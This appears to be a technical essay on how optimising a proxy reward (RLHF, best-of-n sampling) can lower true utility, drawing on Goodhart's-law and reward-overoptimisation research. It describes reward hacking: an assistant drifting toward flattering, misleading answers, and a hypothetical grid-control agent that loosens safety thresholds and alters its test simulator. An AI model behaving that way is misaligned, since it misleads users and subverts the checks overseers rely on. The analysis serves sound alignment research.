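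*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, also ideally results in tilting. The proxy in RLHF is a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They usually measure how far the new policy has moved by its *KL divergence* from the reference, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that if the penalty is the KL divergence divided by β, the tilted distribution is the only optimum.

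After tilting, expected true utility is

E_β[U] = Σ π(x) U(x) e^(βM(x)) / Σ π(x) e^(βM(x)).

Differentiating this with respect to β gives

d/dβ E_β[U] = E_β[UM] − E_β[U] E_β[M] = Cov_β(U, M).

So true utility changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy under the current distribution. The covariance is positive if outcomes with above-average proxy scores also tend to have above-average true utility. By the same calculation, the proxy changes at a rate equal to its variance, which is never negative. The proxy can therefore keep rising while true utility stalls or falls, as *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out.

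At β = 0, the current distribution is the reference policy, so the first step helps only if U and M have positive covariance under that policy. Since M = U + X, this covariance equals Var(U) + Cov(U, X). The first step does harm only if the proxy overrates bad outcomes so strongly that Cov(U, X) is below −Var(U).

Suppose an assistant gives three kinds of answer. A poor answer has a true utility and a proxy score of 0, and a good answer has 1 for both. A flattering answer misleads people, so its true utility is −1, but its proxy score is 2. The reference policy gives a flattering answer one time in a hundred.

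| β | Poor | Good | Flattering | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 1.51 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 2.79 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| 3.89 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The covariance starts at about 0.23, so the first step helps. It reaches zero at β = 1.51, where true utility peaks, and the break-even point is β = 2.79. The system mostly replaces poor answers with good ones at first, but once few poor answers remain, it mostly replaces good answers with flattering ones.

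If the reference policy had already given 70 per cent good answers, 20 per cent flattering ones and 10 per cent poor ones, the covariance would have been −0.25, and true utility would have fallen from the first step. So a reward model that helps an untrained assistant can harm a better one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats RLHF as a tilt, and finds that it improves welfare when the objective is stable and aligned with what people want, but can otherwise amplify the reward model's errors.

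True utility can follow other paths too. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. True utility can also change direction more than once, contrary to their claim that it has at most one turning point for a broad class of methods that includes tilting. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true utility is 1 for scores from 0.5 to 0.6 and above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. As β grows, expected true utility rises from 0.110 to 0.117, falls to 0.098 and then climbs towards 1. An assessor who sees true utility fall below the baseline therefore can't be sure it will stay there.

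### Errors that are independent of true utility

If the error is independent of true utility, selection can't push expected true utility below the reference policy's average. This holds for any method that gives each outcome a weight w(M) that never decreases as the score rises. Such methods include tilting, accepting only outcomes that score above a threshold, and writing n drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one.

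After weighting, expected true utility is

E[U w(M)] / E[w(M)] = E[U] + Cov(U, w(M)) / E[w(M)].

We therefore need to show only that the covariance isn't negative. Let g(u) be the average weight of the outcomes whose true utility is u. With an independent error, g(u) = E[w(u + X)], which never decreases as u rises, and Cov(U, w(M)) equals Cov(U, g(U)). Now draw two outcomes at random, with true utilities U₁ and U₂. The product

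(U₁ − U₂)(g(U₁) − g(U₂))

is never negative, because the two factors never have opposite signs. Its average is twice Cov(U, g(U)), so the covariance isn't negative either.

The proof assumes that these averages are finite but assumes nothing else about the size of the errors. A proxy can therefore be almost pure noise and still do no harm through selection. True utility can fall below the reference average only if the system gives more weight, on average, to outcomes with low true utility, and this requires errors that depend on true utility.

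Running the system can also reduce utility. If selection raises true utility by 0.08 but running the system reduces it by 0.1, people are worse off even with independent errors. They may also be worse off if the reference policy was already below the baseline.

### Light and heavy tails

How much people gain from a proxy with independent errors depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

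Suppose that half of all outcomes are good, with a true utility of 1, and half are bad, with a true utility of 0. The system accepts only outcomes whose proxy score reaches some threshold. The table shows the expected true utility of accepted outcomes for three kinds of error, each independent of true utility: a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e^(−x), and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1.

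| Lowest score accepted | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

To reach a threshold of 5, a good outcome needs an error of 4 and a bad one needs an error of 5. With normal errors, the good outcome is about 110 times as likely to reach the threshold, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, it is about 2.7 times as likely at every threshold in the table. With the heavy-tailed error, the advantage shrinks towards nothing as the threshold rises, because an error large enough to reach 100 is almost as likely to reach 101. The highest scores are then almost no evidence of quality, and true utility returns to the baseline.

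El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal rises and then levels off if the errors are exponential. If the errors follow a power law, it rises and then falls back to its average before selection. Their rule of thumb for errors with thick tails is that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means selecting no fewer than about the top half, and selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

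The rule doesn't fit every case. If the goal is also heavy-tailed, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the goal's tail is heavier, the proxy gets better as selection gets tighter. In one of their examples where the error has the heavier tail, the rule puts the stopping point at one candidate in 256, but the decline starts only at about one in four million. Selecting past the peak, which is what the rule estimates, loses some of the gain, but with independent errors it doesn't make people worse off than the baseline.

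In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty in RLHF prevents this waste. It may not when errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a system could behave as before 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise produce an outcome with an error above a million. This would raise the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. With exponential errors, raising the score by about 10 in the same way would require a divergence of about 10.

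Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true utility is light-tailed, such a policy has practically the same true utility as the reference policy. This part of the argument doesn't require the proxy's error to be independent of true utility. They call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", but true utility only returns to the baseline, which is much milder than a catastrophe in Marklund and colleagues' sense, where it falls below the baseline.

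The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Other policies may have an equally good penalised score and much higher true utility, and training may find one of those instead. Kwa and colleagues think this is the more likely result if developers subtract the penalty in the usual way. They expect true utility to end near the baseline if developers instead hold the KL divergence fixed, because the system can then raise its score most easily by making rare errors more extreme. They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

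They also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. They used both models to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for texts that the larger model would score too highly. A policy that used the best one 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 in score, despite a KL divergence of more than 13.

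Light-tailed scores are strong evidence of light-tailed errors, though the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. If the errors were also independent of true utility, more optimisation would always help. But in experiments with reward models, true utility eventually falls, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the errors depend on true utility.

### Errors that are larger where true utility is low

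An error can depend on true utility even if it averages zero at every level of true utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average true utility of accepted outcomes tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1, because among outcomes with errors, those with true utility near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, since average true utility stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were normal and independent of true utility.

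Optimising the proxy strongly enough does harm in this example if the noisy band runs from −2 to −1 instead. The proxy is still right on average at every level of true utility, and it still covaries positively with true utility at the start. At a threshold of 2, which about 3 per cent of outcomes reach, accepted outcomes have an average true utility of 1.57. At a threshold of 3.5, which about one outcome in 800 reaches, the average is −0.38, below the baseline of 0. At much higher thresholds, almost every accepted outcome comes from the noisy band, so its true utility is between −2 and −1.

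Luck can produce this pattern. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes 100 options with uncertain rewards. One gives a reward that averages 0.9 and is rarely far from it. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, with rewards often close to 0 or 1. A system tries options at random and then imitates those whose reward exceeded some threshold. A fairly high threshold selects mostly the reliable option, but a very high one selects mostly volatile options, and the system then does worse than it did by choosing at random. The loss is tiny in this case, since the average reward is 0.504 for choosing at random and 0.5 for choosing only volatile options.

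El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the loss can be unlimited. In their worst case, the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal's value falls. The highest proxy scores then come from ever worse outcomes, and the expected value of the goal falls to minus infinity. Yet if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the proxy's correlation with the goal starts at 0.995.

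*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a family of examples in which the goal is never negative and averages 1, and worse outcomes tend to have larger errors. In one example, an outcome with goal g has an error above x with probability e^(−g(x² − 1)), for any x above 1. The chance of an error above 3 is then about 45 per cent when g is 0.1, but only about 0.03 per cent when g is 1. Among outcomes that score above 20 on the proxy, the goal averages about 0.0025, compared with 1 overall. Across all outcomes, the error has a power-law tail. Heavier tails did more damage when errors were independent, but in this family a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

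Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish four results of optimising a proxy:

- *No Goodhart*: the proxy stays informative among the highest scores, and the goal reaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the highest scores, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

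Normal errors are the standard benign case. If true utility and an independent error are both normal with variance 1, true utility averages 1.88 among the top 1 per cent of scores and 3.50 among the top millionth, even though the correlation between score and true utility within those groups shrinks towards zero. A vanishing correlation is therefore no reason to withhold a system. A strong result is a reason, because true utility falls to its minimum, which is worse than any baseline not already at that minimum. A weak result doesn't settle the question, since true utility may end above or below the baseline. Papers also use these labels differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for cases where the proxy and true utility become negatively correlated among the highest scores, including cases where true utility only returns to its starting average.

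Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow normal errors to depend on the goal. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive covariance between proxy and goal. Without that assumption, normal errors can also do harm. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, then the covariance between proxy and goal is −0.5. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean but doesn't change its covariances, so the average value of the goal falls at a constant rate as the tilting continues. With normal errors, every later step therefore moves the goal in the same direction as the first.

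### Small errors with large effects

Small errors confined to one situation can still do great harm if the system can stay in that situation. This happens in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where the agent stays at the instrumental goal instead of moving on to the terminal one. Each step is worth −1 at the instrumental goal, a large amount (say 20) at the terminal goal, and 0 in a third, common state. Suppose it takes 100 steps on average to get from the common state to the instrumental goal. One more step leads to the terminal goal, and another leads back to the common state. Going round this loop earns (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 a step.

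The proxy is correct except that it values the instrumental goal at 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, going round the loop earns 0.21 a step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 1. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible average. If people had been going round the loop themselves, they would also have lost the true reward of 0.19 a step that they were earning.

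In data from people going round the loop, the proxy and the true reward would correlate at 0.995, because the mistaken state comes up once in 102 steps. The covariance rule is still correct, but when a system acts over many steps, the outcomes in the rule must be whole sequences of states, including sequences that people never produce. Laidlaw and colleagues prove guarantees for correlated proxies, but also show that penalising changes in an agent's actions may fail to keep its true reward above the reference policy's. They propose penalising changes in the states it visits instead.

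The mistake in this example is a natural one. People often choose vegetables for their health, and a system may conclude that they enjoy them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves that if people's choices account for what each state leads to, a standard method of learning from those choices can treat that future benefit as a reward for being in the state. In the paper's three-state world, this produces the worst policy whenever the terminal goal is valuable enough. The theorem covers only that world, but the paper predicts similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the system can linger in unpleasant states that lead to them.

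### Errors that do no harm, or help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study *policy gradient*, the usual way to train language models on a reward. It changes the model's probabilities in many small steps. In their simplest case, it raises an answer's *logit*, the number that determines the answer's probability, at a rate equal to

(probability of the answer) × (its score − the current average score).

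An answer that scores below the average therefore becomes less likely, and how far below makes little difference. Undervaluing such an answer is harmless unless it is the best one. Mistakes about very rare answers are also harmless for a while, because the first factor is tiny. In the assistant example, the flattering answers were rare and did little damage at first. But the guarantee weakens quickly with more training. In their bound, when the answers are represented by vectors of length 1, each further unit of training time requires the misjudged answers to be about 22,000 times rarer at the start.

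Some proxy errors help training reach the best answer sooner. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and starts with probability 0.001, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and starts with probability 0.1, and all others are worth −1. If the proxy is exactly right, the mediocre answer's logit at first grows about 89 times as fast as the best answer's. Training soon makes the mediocre answer almost certain, and then takes a very long time to move on. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, only the best answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability approaches zero. They assume a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features.

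They found the same effect when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. The model sometimes learned only the easier constraint when it got half a point for each, but it could learn both when it got a point only for satisfying both.

These errors are beneficial only when compared with training on the true reward for a limited time, but they make counting a reward model's mistakes a poor way to judge it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also devised an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes that are probably harmless. This measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

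### What an assessor can estimate

An assessor who has true-utility judgements for a random sample of the reference policy's outcomes can estimate the covariance and so predict the effect of the first step of optimisation. Weighting the same judgements by e^(βM) lets the assessor estimate the effect at larger values of β. A sample of 1,000 answers from the assistant would include about ten flattering ones, enough to reproduce the table roughly.

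If flattering answers were 100 times rarer, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Estimates from such a sample would show true utility rising towards 1, when it would fall back to the baseline at β = 7.4. This break-even value is less than three times the original one, because tilting increases the relative probability of flattering answers exponentially with β.

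The assessor can do better by having people judge only the highest-scoring answers. Scoring is quick, so the assessor can generate 100,000 answers and score them all. About ten would be flattering, and they would be at the top of the list. This works only if the reference policy produces the dangerous outcomes often enough for some to appear in the sample, and if the judges don't overrate flattering answers as the reward model does.

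The assessor can measure the tail of the scores directly, as Kwa and colleagues did, but the tail of the errors is harder to estimate because it requires judgements of true utility for extreme cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that it is hard to tell from a sample whether the errors are independent of the goal. In their worst case, the errors have the same average and variance for good and bad outcomes, so the assessor has to compare the largest errors among bad outcomes with the largest among good ones.

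No sample taken before deployment can show how the system will change its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The developers' test underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, test scores and true scores have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the highest true score of any version is 56,539. The simulation doesn't include users without a recommender, so it shows that the version chosen by the test is far worse than the best one, but not that it is worse than having no recommender.

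## Estimating how much optimisation the proxy can bear

A proxy with known errors may still be safe to optimise up to a point, as it was for the assistant that sometimes flattered its users. To find that point for a real system, developers need a measure of how much they have optimised and some evidence of how true utility changes as they optimise further.

### Measuring the amount of optimisation

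The tilting strength, β, is a poor measure of optimisation because it depends on the proxy's units. If every score doubles, half the β has the same effect. Researchers usually use the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the reference policy instead. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case in which a system draws answers from the reference policy until one falls in some chosen set. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of that set's probability, so accepting only the top 1 per cent of answers gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6.

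In *best-of-n sampling*, the system keeps the highest-scoring of n drafts. If no two drafts tie, the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 4 drafts gives a KL divergence from the original model of 0.64 nats, compared with 5.9 for 1,000 drafts and 10.0 for 60,000. Beyond the first few drafts, each tenfold increase in the number of drafts adds about 2.3 nats. A little optimisation can help a good deal, and OpenAI found that even four drafts gave a significant boost to human preferences.

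### Summaries judged by people

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. Paid labellers compared the summaries.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far an early version of its reward model could be optimised. Varying the KL penalty produced policies with KL divergences of up to about 250 from the starting model, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell further below what the reward model predicted, and the most heavily optimised policies did worse than the starting model. By then, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

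So this curve did pass its break-even point, with people as the judges and the starting model as the baseline. The authors' own summaries are a baseline closer to going without the system, because readers could still read them if it weren't deployed. A policy that matched the authors would win half of these comparisons. In the paper's main results, a model trained on human feedback won 61 per cent, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the authors won 43 per cent. Moderate optimisation therefore raised performance from below this baseline to above it, but heavy optimisation reversed the gain.

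Stiennon and colleagues also tried ROUGE, an older automatic measure that scores a summary by its overlap with a reference summary. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaked sooner under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the imitating models, but about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on feedback. A proxy that can rank a weak system's outputs may therefore be useless for ranking those of a better system.

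### A reward model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its score as true utility. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On 90,000 of those pairs, they trained the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they set to 0 for the starting model.

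The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the divergence. The formulas that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the β of tilting). Roughly, α measures how much the proxy helps and β how quickly its errors outweigh that help. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

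Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference. The size of the model being optimised mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. If this holds generally, developers could use a small model to estimate how much optimisation a proxy can bear, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

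Divergences from different methods are not comparable, however. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n sampling to reach the same results, good or bad. A policy can also change a lot without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. According to a forum discussion of *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the paper used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had.

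Gao and colleagues describe falls from a peak. Unlike Stiennon and colleagues, they do not claim that any of these falls ended below the starting model, but we can use their formulas to calculate where net harm would begin.

### From the peak to the break-even point

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). R returns to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. The break-even distance is therefore twice the peak distance, and the divergence there is four times as large.

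For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so R peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero where ln d = α/β, which makes the break-even distance e (about 2.72) times the peak distance. The divergence at break-even is e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak, so a run that peaks at a divergence of 10 would break even at about 74. R also declines more gently than it does for best-of-n sampling. At twice the peak distance, reinforcement learning still has 61 per cent of its peak gain, while best-of-n sampling has none.

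Neither result requires the values of α and β, which Gao and colleagues plot without listing. An assessor needs to know only where the peak is. Here are three possible peaks for best-of-n sampling:

| Drafts at the peak | Peak distance | Break-even distance | Drafts at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.37 | about 740 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 3.16 | about 59,000 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.80 | about 5 million |

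Gao and colleagues tested at most 60,000 drafts, so under this formula a curve that peaked much later than 32 drafts could not have fallen below the starting model in their experiment. The expense of generating so many drafts would usually be enough to stop developers from passing break-even. Expense is less of a barrier with reinforcement learning, because the computation needed for training does not grow exponentially with the divergence. Without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

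These break-even points use the starting model as the baseline. Suppose instead that going without the system is better than the starting model by an amount h, and let R\* be the peak gain. For best-of-n sampling, the system then matches the baseline at two distances,

peak distance × (1 ± √(1 − h/R\*)).

If h is half the peak gain, the system is worth deploying only when it has been optimised to between 0.29 and 1.71 times the peak distance. If h is greater than the peak gain, no amount of optimisation makes it worth deploying.

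Developers can extend the range by collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model partway through. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain for reinforcement learning is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak and break-even distances are then both k times as large. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and it must fail at some point, since otherwise enough rounds of labelling would increase the gain without limit.

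There are other reasons to be careful about extrapolating. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong near the start and can't show whether the first step helps. Alternatives with a finite slope either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. Both formulas also predict that true utility falls without limit as d grows, which is impossible if outcomes have a worst case. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can. A gold reward model also can't reveal cases where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

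### Later experiments

Some developers train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this case, with half the error of a quadratic fit. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers.

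Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. To look for one, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they drew 600 answers and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons.

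The analysis starts with a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy does not depend on these rewards. An optimised policy with a divergence of K from the reference policy can't gain more than σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so a policy that learns only from them has an expected gain of at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. In the experiments, a rule of this form explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation.

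The sensible divergence budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the budget. If every answer suits every prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain for any policy from 4.17σ to 5.16σ. Collecting more data of the same kind is a slow way to make heavy optimisation safe.

But this rule has no break-even point, because under it the gain levels off once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data and never falls. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for some choice of comparisons, reference policy and proxy, the gain stays near the limit however large K becomes. The rule describes how much improvement the data can support, so an assessor who wants to know how much harm a particular proxy would do needs the whole curve for that proxy.

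### Two proxies for the same five answers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows how much the curves can differ by calculating exact results for a system that can give five answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
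| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy has an expected true reward of 0.3085. Proxy A overrates two rare answers and scores the others almost correctly. Proxy B scores three answers exactly right and a fourth almost correctly, but greatly overrates the most common answer, which is worthless.

With proxy A, true reward peaks at 0.666 under tilting and 0.680 under best-of-n sampling, then declines. With proxy B, both methods lower true reward from the start, so no amount of optimisation is safe. Best-of-n sampling with only two drafts lowers it from 0.3085 to 0.18. The covariance rule predicts this difference, since true reward under the reference policy has a covariance of 0.10 with proxy A and −0.03 with proxy B.

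Wahi follows the tilting up to a strength of 20, where true reward under proxy A is 0.398, far below its peak but still above its starting level of 0.3085. If the tilting continues, true reward falls below that level at a strength of about 25, so anyone who stopped at 20 would not have seen net harm. With best-of-n sampling, true reward peaks at 8 drafts, falls below its starting level at 87, and eventually approaches 0.10.

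The example also tests the break-even formulas. For best-of-n sampling, doubling the peak distance puts the break-even point at about 335 drafts, nearly four times the actual number. For tilting, the peak is at a distance of about 1.08, so the reinforcement learning formula gives a break-even distance of about 2.9. The greatest distance any policy can reach in this example is 2.30, so the formula implies no net harm, but harm begins at 1.78. This is a mild criticism of Gao and colleagues, because their formulas describe averages over many prompts and tilting is only an idealised form of reinforcement learning. But it shows that a curve can rise and fall with the right general shape without breaking even at the distance the formulas give.

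Restricting the system to a few kinds of change sometimes helps. Wahi also considers a limited family of policies, to approximate what someone can achieve by rewriting a prompt. At the edge of this family, true reward is 0.603 under proxy A, because the system can't move entirely to the fifth answer. Under proxy B, it is 0.042, because the restriction doesn't protect against an error in an answer that the system already gives half the time.

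Wahi does give one guarantee that holds for any policy. Let M be the difference between the proxy's largest and smallest errors. Then the gap between average proxy score and average true reward can change by at most

M√(K/2),

where K is the divergence. True reward must therefore have risen if the average proxy score has gained more than this amount. Developers can measure the score and the divergence without judging true utility at all, so they need only a limit on the errors. With proxy A at its peak, the proxy has gained about 0.49 and √(K/2) is about 0.76. If the developers knew that the errors spanned no more than 0.3, they could be sure that true reward had risen by at least 0.25. In fact the errors of proxy A span 1.0, so the guarantee fails, even though true reward has risen by 0.36. Finding M is difficult for the usual reason, that the largest error may belong to an answer nobody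 has seen.

### How much a safe objective must convey

All these experiments involve limited optimisation of a proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask what happens without that limit, and how good a proxy would have to be for unlimited optimisation to be safe.

Their agent knows its environment exactly and chooses whichever policy has the highest expected proxy score. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The baseline, V₀, is the value of the best uninformed policy, such as one that acts at random. They also define a much lower value, V̄, which is the most an agent can expect to achieve by skilfully optimising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants.

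Random behaviour is safe in this theory because V₀ is well above V̄, which is an assumption about the world that the theorems do not derive. The reasoning is that most policies change very little, while most outcomes a very capable agent could bring about are bad. For example, the coding agent for an energy grid is nearly harmless while it acts at random. But if it is capable and its objective is to reduce the number of outages, it may loosen the safety thresholds that cause protective shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code. There would then be fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

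In a numerical version of their simplest case, outcomes are either safe, worth 1, or unsafe, worth 0. Only 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, but 90 per cent of policies lead to safe outcomes. An agent that picks a policy at random therefore averages 0.9, while an agent that optimises an irrelevant objective averages 0.01. The outcomes fall at random into L groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent knows which one, but the designer doesn't. The agent brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.

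To match random behaviour, the proxy's favourite outcome must therefore be safe 90 per cent of the time, averaged over all L groups, although a favourite chosen without information would be safe only 1 per cent of the time. For each group, this requires at least

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits

of information about what the designer wants. The groups have nothing to do with each other, so the information for one is no help with the next, and the proxy needs at least 5.5L bits in total.

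Theorem 1 makes this general. Define the *attainability* of an outcome as the probability that a capable agent that tries to bring it about will succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. To keep expected true reward at or above a safety threshold V†, the proxy must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about true reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability V̄ plus half the standard deviation of true reward under the best irrelevant objective. If the threshold is the baseline, V₀, this is a condition for avoiding net harm.

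In the simple case, p is 1/L. A million groups would require about 5.5 million bits, which is less than a megabyte, and a billion groups would require about 700 megabytes. Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, each with a yes-or-no label, so it can convey at most 300,000 bits, which is enough for about 54,000 groups.

### Testing the assumptions

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information is prohibitive. For the coding agent, they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome in full is different from picking out some safe one, and the information needed for that depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million were safe, the figure of 5.5 bits would become about 17, and it would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes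 were almost unimaginably rare. Nobody has measured this rarity or the attainability of outcomes, and the theorem's practical importance depends on both.

Stiennon and colleagues' results are evidence against the assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Their larger reward model was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, but it agreed with labellers on summaries of news articles 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. But their earlier reward model failed on the strange summaries that heavy optimisation produced, which are the kind of outcome the theorem is about.

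Theorem 2 allows some generalisation by dividing outcomes into cells, with the same true reward throughout each cell, and replacing the attainability of an outcome with that of a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly reduces the information required, because the outcomes in a cell should be about equally attainable, and in a deterministic world the cell is then no more attainable than any one of them. But p refers to the *most* attainable cell, and one cell might contain every future in which the grid runs much as it does now. Each of those futures, with its particular weather and demand, is extremely unlikely to be attainable, but an agent can almost always bring about one of them by doing nothing. If people value them all about equally, p is close to 1 and the theorem requires only a few bits. A safe objective might still be hard to write, but the theorem would no longer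 be a reason to think so.

The information can also come from sources other than the labels or rules that the designers supply for the purpose. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a lot of human writing, which contains far more than 300,000 bits about what people want. This information counts under the theorem too, as long as the finished proxy reflects it.

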